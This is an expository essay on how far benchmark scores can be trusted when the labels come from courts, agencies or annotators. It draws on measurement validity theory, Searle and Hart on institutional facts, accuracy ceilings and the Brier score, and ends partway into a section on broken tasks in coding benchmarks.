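# Validity of benchmarks when ground truth is unstable or depends on institutions

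## Benchmarks, labels and validity

A benchmark is a fixed set of cases with recorded answers and a scoring rule, used to compare systems. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) traces the practice to the 1960s, when computer buyers ran the same test program on several machines to choose which one to purchase. Machine learning researchers adopted it in the late 1980s. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, had paid for years of optimistic work on translation and vision but had no good way to tell whether any of it had made progress. So it defined narrow problems, published data for building systems, and scored every system on further data that the builders had not seen. Researchers now decide which methods to take seriously largely by their benchmark results, and benchmarks have spread into medicine, law, meteorology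 and sociology.

Almost anyone who can read can label a handwritten "7" correctly, but for many questions of practical interest, the recorded answer comes from an institution, such as a court, tax office, hospital or welfare agency. Institutions make mistakes, contradict themselves and change their rules, and some react to predictions about their own decisions. This raises the question of what a score can mean under those conditions, a kind of question that is old in psychological testing but fairly new in machine learning.

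### The parts of a benchmark

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) divides a benchmark into four parts: a learning problem, a dataset, a scoring rule and a public ranking. For example, a welfare agency could make a benchmark from 10,000 closed claims for disability benefit. The learning problem is to read a claim file and answer "award" or "refuse". The dataset is the 10,000 files with the agency's decisions, split into 8,000 that developers may use freely and 2,000 that they may not use until the end. The scoring rule counts how often a system's answer differs from the agency's on those 2,000. The ranking lists the systems from best to worst.

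The agency's decision on a claim is that claim's label, the answer recorded as correct. All the labels together are called the ground truth. The term overstates what the labels establish, because the scoring program treats the recorded awards and refusals as true without access to the claimant's health or the benefit statute. Depending on the kind of record, a decision may make an answer true, report that it is true, or only serve as a proxy for the truth.

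People usually want to use the score to measure something beyond the column itself. Psychologists call this the construct. Here it could be medical need, legal entitlement, or just this agency's behaviour. Problems arise because the same 2,000 files and the same score could be used for all three.

### From the cases at hand to the cases to come

A score describes the evaluation cases. Nearly everyone who reads it wants to know about future cases. Call the system $f$, the number of evaluation cases $N$, each file $x_i$ and its label $y_i$. The loss $\ell$ is the penalty for one answer; in the simplest version it is 0 when the system matches the label and 1 when it does not. The empirical error is the average loss over the evaluation set:

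$$\hat{R}(f) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

If a system disagrees with the agency on 300 of the 2,000 claims, its empirical error is 0.15. The expected error is the average loss over the whole population of claims from which the evaluation set came, including the ones nobody has filed yet:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{X,Y}\left[\ell\left(f(X), Y\right)\right]$$

Nobody can observe this second quantity. The first estimates it well if three conditions hold.

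One assumption is that the evaluation data are independent of the system. If the 2,000 files leaked into its training data, a low error may show only that the system memorised them. Independence can also be lost gradually, when researchers test on the same data for years and keep whatever scores well.

The cases must also be independent draws from one distribution. Five claims from one household that all depend on the same doctor's letter carry less information than five unrelated claims, and a sample from a single regional office describes only that office. It is easy to break this condition without noticing. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe how researchers rebuilt ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, by following the original procedure. Existing systems did about 11 to 14 per cent worse on the new pictures. The drop was smaller for newer, more accurate systems,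 which is hard to reconcile with years of over-use of the original benchmark as the cause, so the researchers attributed it to subtle differences in how they had collected the pictures.

The third condition is that the benchmark has enough cases. MIT's *Lecture 7 notes* (2024) give the standard error of an average over $N$ independent cases as $\sqrt{\sigma^2/N}$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of a single case. For an error rate of 0.15, the standard error is about 0.8 of a percentage point on 2,000 claims. On 100 claims it would be about 3.6 points, which would obscure most of the differences on a typical ranking.

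If all three conditions hold, the system would disagree with the agency on about 15 per cent of claims over a long run of similar claims. That is useful to know, but the $Y$ in the second formula is still the agency's decision, and collecting another million claims would not change that.

### Validity belongs to the conclusion

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated conclusion drawn from a score. Samuel Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, argued that validity is a property of the meaning someone gives to a score and of any action they take based on it, not of the test itself. Psychologists had spoken of valid tests for decades. Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, likewise treats interpretations and uses as the things to validate.

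On a rival view, which Freiesleben and Zezulka call the correspondence account, validity belongs to the measurement, and a test is valid if, for example, the attribute it is supposed to measure causes the scores. They set this view aside because they want to know what people may infer from benchmarks, and people can draw many inferences from one benchmark. Their choice seems more useful for institutional labels. The 15 per cent error supports "this system usually reproduces the agency's decisions" rather well and "this system usually identifies people who are too ill to work" much less well, and a single verdict on the benchmark would hide this difference.

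A conclusion needs more support the further it goes beyond what was measured. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. One might conclude from this result that the system can also solve linear algebra questions from a textbook, or that it reasons about mathematics like a human expert. The second conclusion needs far more support because it concerns something nobody can observe directly.

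Freiesleben and Zezulka write the general form of such an inference as

$$M(F) \wedge A \rightarrow I$$

where $M(F)$ is the measured performance of a set of systems $F$, $A$ is the set of assumptions and $I$ is the conclusion. Score and assumptions together have to imply the conclusion. This is a demanding standard, and a practical one. If you can describe a world in which the score is real, every listed assumption holds and the conclusion is still false, then an assumption is missing from the list.

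The procedure for filling in $A$ has four steps, and the benefit benchmark can go through them.

1. State the inference. Say it is that the system gives a legally wrong answer to about 15 per cent of claimants.
2. List its conditions. The three statistical ones are there. So is the condition that the agency's decisions match what the statute requires.
3. Weigh the evidence for and against each condition. Suppose appeal tribunals reverse a third of the refusals that reach them. Claimants do not appeal at random, so this doesn't show that a third of all refusals are wrong. It does make it hard to maintain that the decisions and the law coincide.
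4. Narrow the inference until the evidence can carry it. What survives is that, on claims like these, the system disagrees with the agency about 15 per cent of the time.

The surviving conclusion is duller than the one at the start, but the evidence supports it.

Narrowing can also change the kind of conclusion drawn from a benchmark. Freiesleben and Zezulka apply the same steps to ImageNet, starting from the inference that a system's error rate there is its error rate at classifying images in general. That inference fails because error rates rise sharply when the pictures change even slightly, and because by one estimate about a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, although the benchmark records only one. The ranking of systems is much more stable, since those that do well on ImageNet tend to do well on other image collections too. Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore keep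 the ranking and give up the error rate as a general measure. The ranking is enough for an engineer who wants to know whether a new method is an improvement.

Messick's account also helps identify the missing assumptions. He describes two main ways in which scores mislead. A test can leave out part of the construct, as a benefit benchmark would if it held only back injuries. Scores can also reflect something irrelevant to the construct. For example, a system can score well by spotting a form that the agency's clerks attach to files they mean to refuse, or score poorly because half the medical letters are scanned too badly for it to read.

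### Five kinds of validity

Different conclusions need different conditions, and Freiesleben and Zezulka sort them into five kinds.

| Kind | What it lets one conclude | Condition in the benefit benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Internal | The error on these cases is the expected error on this learning problem | The 2,000 claims are unseen, independent and numerous enough |
| External | The result carries over to other relevant benchmarks | Claims from other regions give similar results |
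| Content | The result holds for the task the benchmark is meant to represent | Files, labels and scoring rule capture "deciding entitlement" |
| Consequential | Better performance means greater usefulness in an application | The scoring rule weighs a wrongful refusal by the harm it does |
| Auxiliary | The best score marks the limit of what anyone could predict | Developers tried varied systems, and the files hold every relevant fact |

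Their example of the consequential kind is WeatherBench, a benchmark for weather forecasts. Their example of the auxiliary kind is the Fragile Families Challenge, a contest to predict how the lives of a group of teenagers would turn out.

These categories are not settled. A later version of the same paper lists five inferences instead (generalization, extrapolation, conceptualization, predictability and decision). Salaudeen and colleagues list five kinds of validity, including criterion validity, which means agreement with an accepted standard, but no auxiliary kind. Messick objected to treating consequences as a separate type because he thought the consequences of using a test were part of what its scores mean. The choice of names matters little. An agency that wants to let a system decide claims needs to know whether the scoring rule reflects the harm of a wrongful refusal, whatever that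 property is called.

### How benchmark builders argue for validity

Raji and colleagues made the best-known complaint that the field skips this work. Their paper's title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that claims to hold everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, and the last door, marked "Everything Else", leads outside. They argue that benchmarks of "general" ability have the same flaw, because a finite collection, put together in a particular place from what was available, cannot represent vision or language as a whole. Their two main examples are GLUE and ImageNet. GLUE is a suite of English-language tasks that its creators presented as a test of general language understanding. They got 30 proposals from an informal survey of colleagues and filtered them largely on practical grounds such as licensing and file format. Of the images in ImageNet's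 2011 version whose origin researchers could trace, 45 per cent came from the United States and only about 1 per cent each from China and India.

This seems right about claims of general ability. But it would be too strong to say that nothing carries over from one dataset to another, since model rankings on ImageNet have held up well on other datasets.

Raji and colleagues argued from a few prominent cases, whereas *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the literature systematically. The search began with 46,114 papers published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading machine learning and language processing conferences. Of these, 2,189 mentioned both benchmarks and language models in their titles or abstracts, and GPT-4o mini narrowed them to 522. Twenty-nine expert reviewers read those and kept the 445 that introduced a new or substantially changed benchmark.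 They coded each paper for what the benchmark was meant to measure, its tasks, its scoring rule and the paper's conclusions.

Most of the papers (78.2 per cent) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 per cent of those definitions were contested. A typical example is "harmlessness". Fewer than one benchmark in ten used complete real-world tasks. Only 16.0 per cent of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest cannot directly tell whether a gap between two systems is real or due to chance. Just over half of the papers (53.4 per cent) offered some evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to.

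Some of these numbers are less reliable than others. A second reviewer independently coded 46 of the papers, and agreement averaged 0.524 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is the level expected by chance. It is fairly easy to check whether a paper ran a statistical test, but calling a definition "contested" is a judgement on which two experts could reasonably differ. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, some of which are influential.

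Bean and colleagues find that GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, is generally valid for measuring performance on grade-school maths. Systems do noticeably worse on new questions of the same sort, though, probably because the originals have leaked into training data. Bean and colleagues worry that readers will stretch the score from "math problems" to "logical reasoning". As with the benefit claims, the broader conclusion needs further argument.

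### The labels themselves

As a remedy, Raji and colleagues propose building benchmarks around concrete, well-scoped tasks with a real context. The benefit benchmark seems to meet that standard very well, since it has one task, real files and real decisions. But moving from "language understanding" to real decisions also makes the agency the source of the right answer.

Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the phenomenon, measure only that, sample representatively, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for test items leaking into training data, use statistics, analyse errors, and justify validity. None is specifically about whether the recorded answers are correct. The closest advice in their checklist is to verify the quality of the items and to choose scoring rules that allow for variation in subjective labels. Yet 81.3 per cent of the benchmarks they reviewed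 relied at least partly on exact matching, which gives credit only for reproducing the recorded answer.

Wrong labels can bias a benchmark's rankings as well as add noise. Suppose the agency misapplies the statute in 10 per cent of the evaluation claims. A system that copies every agency decision, including the mistakes, has an empirical error of zero, while a system that applies the statute perfectly has an error of 10 per cent and ranks below it. Relying on rankings instead of error rates worked for ImageNet, but it doesn't help here because the mistakes favour the system that copies them.

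Both error formulas take each $y_i$ as given. Anyone who reads "85 per cent agreement with the agency" as "85 per cent correct" also assumes that the labels are right, and that they would still be right if the agency considered the same claims again next year.

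## How institutions make or record the right answer

A court that convicts a man of burglary changes his legal position, whereas a doctor who diagnoses pneumonia does not change the patient's lungs. A benchmark can use either decision as a label and score answers against it in the same way. But because only the conviction creates the fact it records, a system's disagreement with the label means something different in each case.

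A constitutive label is true because an authorised body decided it. For example, an inventor holds a patent because the patent office granted it, and did not hold it before then. An evidential label reports a fact that was already true independently of the report, so it can be wrong. Examples are a diagnosis and a court's finding that a witness lied. A proxy label is a recorded quantity that somebody uses in place of the construct, such as arrests in place of crimes. Evidential and proxy labels differ in whether the institution was trying to answer the question. A doctor who diagnoses pneumonia is trying to find out whether the patient has it, but a police officer who makes an arrest isn't trying to measure the crime rate.

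### One burglary, three benchmarks

Suppose a judge sitting without a jury convicts a man of burgling a shop on 3 March. His sister testified that he spent that evening at her flat, but the judge found that she was lying. Three research teams put the case into their benchmarks.

If a benchmark tests whether systems can predict how trials end, the correct label for a man who was convicted is "convicted". A system that reads the evidence and answers "acquitted" is wrong, even if the man did not commit the crime. If someone later finds dated security footage showing he was elsewhere at the time, he has strong grounds for an appeal, but his conviction stands until a court overturns it.

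Another team wants systems that detect lies, and labels the sister's testimony "lie". She either believed what she said or she didn't, and nothing the judge said afterwards could change that. If a system answers "truthful", either the judge or the system is wrong, and the score always blames the system. Suppose judges are right about lying with probability $q$, the system is right with probability $p$, and their mistakes are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is

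$$\frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q)+q(1-p)}$$

With the made-up values $q = 0.8$ and $p = 0.9$, the system agrees with the judges about 74 per cent of witnesses and is right in about 69 per cent of the disagreements. Someone who saw only the 74 per cent score would not suspect that the system was more accurate than the judges. In reality, a convincing liar would often fool both, which would raise agreement without making either more accurate.

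The last team wants to know which residents of the city commit burglaries. It labels everyone with a burglary conviction "burglar" and everyone else "not a burglar". A neighbour who has burgled four houses without getting caught is labelled "not a burglar", so a system that correctly identifies him is marked wrong. Auditing the court's work would not improve this label, because the list of convictions is accurate and the court made no error about a man who never came before it. The team would need another source, such as anonymous interviews in which people report their own offences.

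The entry "convicted" is constitutive for the team that predicts trials, a proxy for the team that studies burglary, and would be evidential for anyone asking whether the man entered the shop. The relation between the entry and the right answer depends on the question as well as the record, so naming the source of the labels in a benchmark's documentation is not enough to establish it.

### Facts that exist because people accept them

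*Social Ontology* (Searle, 2006) explains how a decision can make something true. A twenty-dollar bill is money because people collectively accept that paper of this sort has that status, not because of its physics or chemistry. Searle's general formula is "X counts as Y in context C". For example, X could be a judge pronouncing the word "guilty", Y a conviction, and C a trial in a court with jurisdiction, without which the word would not convict anyone.

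Such rules can build on one another. Making certain noises counts as uttering an English sentence, uttering that sentence counts as making a promise, and making the promise counts as entering a contract. The resulting statuses carry rights and duties, which Searle calls deontic powers. He thinks these powers explain why people have statuses at all. A conviction gives the prison authority to hold the man, which no description of what he did on 3 March could do by itself.

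Searle also separates two questions that people tend to confuse: whether a fact depends on us for its existence, and whether a statement is a matter of opinion. As a rough test for the first, he asks whether the thing could have existed if there had never been any conscious beings. The gravitational pull between the earth and the moon passes this test, unlike money. It is a matter of opinion whether Rembrandt was a better painter than Rubens, but not whether he was born in 1606. Money and convictions depend on us, yet someone who denies that our burglar has a conviction is mistaken.

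A label, though, is only a record of such a fact. Searle notes that entries in a bank's ledger represent money and are not themselves money. In the same way, a row in a court database represents a conviction, and if a clerk types the wrong case number, the row is false whatever the judge's authority. *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts* describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the man buys pork chops and the detective writes "bacon", the detective can fix the mistake by correcting his list, but a shopper who was supposed to buy bacon can't fix his mistake that way. A two-year prison sentence works like the shopping list, because if the prison releases a prisoner after one year, the mistake is the prison's. The court database works like the detective's list, and a benchmark builder who downloads it copies its typing errors.

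### When an official ruling is wrong

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued in *The Concept of Law* (1961) that a judge can be wrong about guilt even if the judge's word makes a man guilty. He used the example of an official scorer in a game, and *Final But Not Infallible. Two Dimensions Of Judicial Decisions* (1998) sets out his reasoning. The rules make the scorer's rulings final, so the score he announces is the one that counts. But the game also has a scoring rule, which he has a duty to apply as well as he can and which everyone else can use to criticise his rulings. People could play a game with no scoring rule except the scorer's own choice, but Hart pointed out that this game, which he called "scorer's discretion", would be a different one.

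Baseball's official scorers are a real example of the kind of scorer Hart describes. According to Baseball Rules Academy's *9.01 Official Scorer (General Rules)*, the scorer makes a preliminary call by the start of the next plate appearance on any play that needs judgement, then has 24 hours after the game to confirm or revise it. Clubs and players may not protest to the scorer. Allowing revisions makes sense only if the first call can be wrong, and it means that a dataset compiled on the evening of the game may have different labels from one compiled two days later.

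A judge who convicts an innocent man raises a harder puzzle, which the legal theorist D. W. P. Ruiter described in 1993. Some statements bring about the state of affairs they describe. If "X is guilty" is one of them, the judge's false description becomes true because the judge pronounced it. *Final But Not Infallible* resolves the puzzle by separating two discussions in which the judge takes part. In the dispute between the parties, the judge ends the matter by declaring an outcome. In the second discussion, the judge must justify the decision to the parties, and "X is guilty" is a claim about law and fact that people can argue against, for instance on appeal. The declaration holds until a court overturns it, even if the claim is false.

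This makes "guilty" an ambiguous label in a benchmark. The label for our burglar is right if it means that the court convicted him, but it could be wrong if it means that he committed burglary as the statute defines it. To show that it is wrong, a critic has to name the rule that the judge was supposed to apply and show that it gives a different answer on the facts. It isn't enough that the critic dislikes the outcome or that a system gives a different answer with high confidence.

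Hart accepted that judges have discretion, and even make law, at the margins of rules, where a rule gives no clear answer, as Shiner (2011) points out in *Hart on Judicial Discretion*. He denied only that this turned law into a game of "scorer's discretion", in which the score is whatever the scorer decides. Hart's critic Ronald Dworkin compared two orders a sergeant might receive. "Take the five most experienced men" leaves room for judgement, but the sergeant can still choose wrongly. An order to pick any five men allows almost any choice. Dworkin thought Hart's theory left judges in hard cases as free as the sergeant who may pick anyone. Shiner replies that nobody can establish that courts are free of legal standards in this way. He adds that a court following its own earlier precedents is not in a chain of command like the army's.

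The disagreement matters for scoring. If a case resembles the order to take the most experienced men, a system that departs from a correct label has applied the rule badly. If it resembles the order to pick any five, the system has only failed to guess what one official would choose. In Shiner's view, even hard legal cases have better and worse answers, though perhaps not always a single right one.

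### The choices behind a ground truth

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, argue that every ground truth is a human construction. They list the decisions that go into one: where, when and whom to observe, which features to record, who defines the possible labels, and who applies them. Teams that decide differently produce different ground truths for the same task.

The argument is most persuasive for physical measurements, where one might expect the labels not to depend on human choices. One group's system for sorting the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain reached 74 per cent accuracy. After the group assigned the same pixels to 5 broader classes, a newly trained system reached 92 per cent. Högberg and colleagues say that nobody can call either ground truth right without knowing what it will be used for. People choosing a landing site for a rover have to decide how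 much accuracy they need and which distinctions matter. A system that merges two kinds of sand is little help to them, however high its score, if a rover would get stuck in only one of the two.

At least part of such a gain can come from merging the classes alone. Confusing two classes that have been merged no longer counts as an error, so merging can never lower the accuracy of a given set of answers. Random guessing is right about 7 per cent of the time with 14 equally common classes and 20 per cent of the time with 5.

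Other choices are harder to notice from the finished dataset. A catalogue of "fresh" craters on Mars included a crater only if an earlier image showed the site without it and a later image showed it, so recent craters in places nobody had photographed before they formed were left out. In a popular benchmark of mushrooms, based on an Audubon Society field guide, the "poisonous" class also contains mushrooms of unknown edibility. No record survives of which ones they were, so nobody can work out how often a system is marked wrong for correctly recognising a harmless mushroom. Hospitals may use the same diagnostic label in somewhat different ways, so pooling their records can mix several ground truths.

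Högberg and colleagues want researchers to acknowledge these choices, build several ground truths for the same problem, and compare results on each. They also want a standard vocabulary for the limits of a ground truth, documentation of the contexts it suits, and better teaching on the subject. They call the aim "situated reliability", meaning reliability in a particular context. For the burglary case, a team could score each system against the trial verdicts, the verdicts after appeal, and the opinions of independent lawyers who had read the same files. If a system came first on all three, that result would deserve more trust than first place on the trial verdicts alone.

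Högberg and colleagues also answer several opposing views. They argue that different choices would have produced a different ground truth, so it is not just the best available representation of natural facts. They point out that medical experts disagree with one another and with their own earlier assessments, which counts against treating an expert as an oracle or a neutral sensor. They grant that more data, or more kinds of data, may improve performance across contexts, but say it cannot remove the choices. They accept that documentation takes work and say the work is necessary.

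The reply about experts is convincing for evidential labels but not for constitutive ones, since "convicted" can be true even if the judge is fallible. The reply about natural facts is weaker than it seems. Maps of Mars with 5 and 14 classes can both be accurate. People choose the categories, but the terrain determines which one applies, just as a mushroom is poisonous or not regardless of how the field guide classifies it.

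Searle's distinction shows that a label can depend entirely on human decisions without being a matter of opinion. Högberg and colleagues also describe the making of ground truths as interpretative, contingent "and therefore subjective", but subjectivity does not follow from the other two. In the burglary case, a legislature defined the offence, the police chose whom to investigate, prosecutors chose the charge, and a judge decided. Yet "convicted" is exactly right, and anyone with access to the court file can confirm it. The terrain labels depend much less on human decisions and are probably less certain. How much a label depends on human decisions is therefore a poor guide to whether it is correct. It is more useful to know which decisions people made, which Högberg and colleagues' proposals would reveal.

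### Who has authority over the labels

In Searle's formula, a judge's authority comes from the context C. Legal rules give the court jurisdiction and determine which other courts can overturn its decisions. Benchmark builders seldom hold such an office, but Branford and Kraft (2026) argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that some have great power anyway. Annotators' labels tend to reflect the client's views, because annotators depend on the work for income and follow strict instructions under supervision. Once a benchmark is widely used, developers tune their systems to it, and buyers, journalists and regulators rely on the scores. The companies with the most influence over this process also build and sell the systems. Branford and Kraft call the result a structural injustice, which can arise without anyone intending harm but which powerful companies could change.

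One of their examples is Perspective API, an automated service that rates how toxic a text is. The widely used benchmark RealToxicityPrompts uses it to score what language models write. Despite its biases, the service became an accepted standard of toxicity in a large body of research. Collective acceptance like this creates some facts, such as which system ranks first on RealToxicityPrompts. But it can't make a cruel remark harmless, so the rating is at best evidence of how harmful a text is.

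Branford and Kraft also discuss FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems that Epoch AI produced with funding from OpenAI. OpenAI then advertised its o3 model's results on the benchmark, and the two companies kept their partnership secret until o3's release. This is a good reason to ask who could see the problems in advance, but OpenAI's funding could not change which answers were correct, because the answers are mathematical. Control over a benchmark threatens its labels more when they express a judgement about what is acceptable.

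Many institutional categories express value judgements. *Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) uses the philosophical term "thick concept" for words like "intelligent", which both describe and praise people. Some intelligence researchers tried to avoid disputes about the word by defining intelligence statistically, as the hidden factor that explains why people who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li reply that values still influence which abilities researchers study and which forms of validity they require. Researchers often defend a test by showing that it predicts success at school or work, and those outcomes matter because people value them. "Toxic" and "fit for work" raise the same difficulty because they also combine description with a value judgement.

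Values also affect how much evidence an institution should demand, since some errors do more harm than others. Criminal courts require strong proof because wrongful convictions are especially harmful. A defendant who is 80 per cent likely to have committed a burglary should therefore be acquitted. If a benchmark labels his acquittal "did not do it", a system that answers "he did it" will be marked wrong even though it is probably right.

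One objection to Branford and Kraft is that anyone may publish a rival benchmark. They answer that publishing a benchmark does not get others to adopt it, and that the most popular ones increasingly come from well-funded laboratories. This seems right. They also reject the objection that some research is simply expensive, calling it a self-fulfilling prophecy of the current system. This reply is less convincing, because training a large model would cost a lot under any scoring rule. They accept that science needs shared standards, but they want people with conflicting perspectives to test those standards and regulators to support repeated evaluations for particular places and uses.

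An institution's power or interest in an outcome does not show that a particular label is wrong. A tax office has an interest in revenue, but its ruling on a given return may still apply the statute correctly. Power matters more after someone finds a mistake. A person convicted of a crime can usually appeal to a higher court, but someone who finds a wrong label in a benchmark may have to persuade the people who put it there.

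## Relevance and solvability as tests of a benchmark

A bad choice of cases can make a benchmark's score useless even if every label is an accurate record. *Using Benchmarking to Advance Research* (Sim, Easterbrook and Holt, 2003), a software engineering paper, offers criteria for that choice. It lists seven properties of a successful benchmark: accessibility, affordability, clarity, relevance, solvability, portability and scalability. Most of these concern how easily people can obtain, run and reuse the benchmark, but relevance and solvability bear more directly on what people can conclude from the results.

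Heckman and Williams, in *On Establishing a Benchmark for Evaluating Static Analysis Alert Prioritization and Classification*, applied the list to tools that sort automatic warnings about possible bugs. They take relevance to require representative cases and performance measures that suit the benchmark's intended comparison. They take solvability to mean that completing the tasks and obtaining correct measurements isn't difficult. *Benchmarking*, Prechelt's lecture slides on the 2003 paper, instead explains solvability as requiring that the methods under test be able to "succeed". A benchmark of 100 recorded coin tosses would be trivial to run and score, yet no system could do well on it except by luck. Prechelt's reading is more useful for institutional labels, since an agency's decisions may depend on information the system never receives.

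Definitions of relevance also vary. *Object Database Benchmarks* (2017) reports that in 1993 Jim Gray, who worked on databases, required a benchmark to cover the aspects of performance that appeal to the most potential users. This definition favours benchmarks with broad appeal, which may be irrelevant to a welfare office with an unusual caseload. The same work describes Gray's four criteria (relevance, portability, simplicity and scalability) as conflicting.

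*Good Benchmarks* (Bercovich, 2026) gives a more recent list, which draws on the review of tasks for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents do technical jobs through a computer's command line. Bercovich requires tasks to be verifiable, well specified, solvable, difficult, realistic, valuable, graded on the outcome, and robust. A task is verifiable if a program can almost always tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. It is well specified if two experts who read the description would write interchangeable checks, so that any solution that passed one would pass the other. Whoever writes the task must show that it is solvable by supplying a solution or a convincing argument that one exists. A task is realistic if someone is paid to do this work and would recognise it as their job.

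Bercovich judges the realism of each task separately. Sim, in *Benchmarking*, a talk on the 2003 theory, instead calls for a representative sample of the problems in a field, and describes the choice of sample as the most controversial part of a benchmark's design. The two standards lead to different benchmarks because Bercovich also wants every task to be hard. A benefits office handles many easy claims, so a benchmark of its hardest claims could contain only realistic tasks and still be a poor guide to how much of the office's work a system could do.

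### What "solvable" can mean

Calling a task "solvable" can mean that the input determines the answer, that a competent person could reach it with the resources allowed, or that the scorer would accept it.

In *TRACE* (2026), where agents look for a planted cause in simulated operational data, a task is solvable if the cause can be determined from the data they can see. A checking program is given the true cause but otherwise reads only the visible data. It tests whether the signal is detectable, stronger than the strongest distraction, and distinguishable from rival causes, without solving the task itself. Under Bercovich's definition, someone who knows exactly what to do should be able to finish within the task's resource limits. *Gym-Anything for Robotics* (2026) has a weaker test of solvability. A simulated robot must be physically able to make every interaction the task needs, such as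 pouring a 150 mL glass of wine without drips, but it need not complete a full run. A separate criterion requires the scorer to give full credit to every valid solution.

A benefit claim can satisfy one of these conditions and fail another. If the official relied on a specialist's letter that is missing from the file, the input doesn't determine the answer. If the letter is on page 3,900 of a 4,000-page file and the system may read only 200 pages, the input determines the answer but nobody could reliably find it. If the letter is easy to find and plainly entitles the claimant to the benefit, but the agency refused by mistake, a careful reader would reach the right answer and be marked wrong. Auditors have also found this fault in benchmarks built on written policies. A system can also get full credit for a guess, if it answers "award" on the file with the missing letter and the agency did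 award the benefit.

### The accuracy ceiling

When the input does not determine the label, the accuracy of any system is limited. Suppose officials granted 700 of 1,000 claims with identical files and refused the other 300. A system given only the file cannot distinguish the granted claims from the refused ones. If it always answers "award", it matches 70 per cent of the decisions. If it imitates the officials by answering "award" at random 70 per cent of the time, it matches only $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 58$ per cent on average. No strategy has an expected accuracy above 70 per cent.

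The general formula follows from the same reasoning. Let $P(Y = y \mid X = x)$ be the probability that a case with input $x$ has the label $y$. A system that answers $y$ is right with exactly that probability, so its best answer is the likeliest label. A random mixture of answers has an average accuracy between those of the answers it mixes, so it cannot do better. The accuracy ceiling $A^{*}$ is the average of the best achievable probability over all inputs:

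$$A^{*} = \mathbb{E}_{X}\left[\max_{y} P(Y = y \mid X)\right]$$

Suppose the 2,000 evaluation claims of the benefit benchmark consist of 1,000 on which officials would always agree, 600 on which they would split 70 to 30, and 400 on which they would split evenly. The ceiling is $0.5 \times 1 + 0.3 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.81$, or 81 per cent. A system that scores 78 per cent can gain only 3 more points, although a reader who assumed a ceiling of 100 per cent would think it could gain 22.

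A score well above the ceiling suggests a problem with the test. If all 2,000 files were identical and split 70 to 30, chance would move the score of an "always award" system by about one point either way. A score of 85 per cent would suggest that the labels had leaked into the system's training data, or that the files were not identical. For example, a reference number might show which official handled each claim. If seven of the ten officials always award and the other three always refuse, that number raises the ceiling from 70 to 100 per cent. The system would gain the extra 30 points by learning about the officials, without learning more about illness or the law.

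The ceiling limits only agreement with the agency, and builders can rarely measure it directly, because they cannot have officials decide the same file many times. Two decisions per file are enough to bound it. Suppose two officials, chosen at random and working separately, decide every file and agree on 58 per cent of them. This could happen if officials split 70 to 30 on every file, which would put the ceiling at 70 per cent. It could also happen if all officials agree on 16 per cent of files and split evenly on the rest, which would put the ceiling at 58 per cent. These are the extremes, so the true ceiling lies between 58 and 70 per cent, provided the officials saw only the information given to the system.

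*BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) lists 46 criteria for a good benchmark, which include stating the metric's floor and ceiling and reporting how humans and random guessing perform. These figures matter when a system is compared with people. On the same files, one official matches another 58 per cent of the time, while a system that always answers "award" matches an official 70 per cent of the time. The system would look better than a human official without reading the files. A low best score is also hard to interpret, because it may reflect a low ceiling or poor methods. The same problem arises in attempts to predict how people's lives will turn out.

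### Scoring probabilities

Accuracy gives no credit for knowing how uncertain a decision is. A builder can instead require each system to state a probability $q$ that the agency awarded the claim, and set the penalty at $(1-q)^2$ if it did and $q^2$ if it refused. This is the Brier score, on which lower is better. If officials award a share $p$ of such claims, the expected penalty is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

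Only $(q-p)^2$ depends on the system, and it is zero when $q = p$, so a system does best on average by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. Some plausible penalties are not proper. If the penalty were the distance between $q$ and the outcome (1 for an award, 0 for a refusal), the expected penalty at $p = 0.7$ would be $0.7 - 0.4q$, and a system would do best by falsely stating certainty, $q = 1$.

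Three systems might give probabilities of 0.51, 0.7 and 1 that officials will award claims with identical files, when the officials in fact award 70 per cent of them. If a probability above one half counts as "award", all three systems are 70 per cent accurate. Their expected Brier penalties are about 0.246, 0.21 and 0.30, so the system that states the officials' actual rate ranks first and the overconfident one ranks last. Even the best system has a penalty of 0.21, because identical files give no basis for predicting which claims the officials will refuse.

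Changing the scoring rule from accuracy to the Brier score also changes what the benchmark measures. Accuracy measures how often a system names the recorded decision, while the Brier score also reflects how closely the system's predicted probabilities match how often the agency reaches each decision on similar files. Those frequencies would interest a claimant deciding whether to apply or an auditor looking for inconsistent decisions.

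### Broken tasks in a coding benchmark

Code benchmarks are useful for finding unsolvable tasks because auditors can rerun the tests and read the reference solution. SWE-Bench Pro takes its tasks from the change histories of software projects. A system receives a description of a feature and must write code that passes new tests without breaking what already works. On the 731 public tasks, the pass rate of leading systems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

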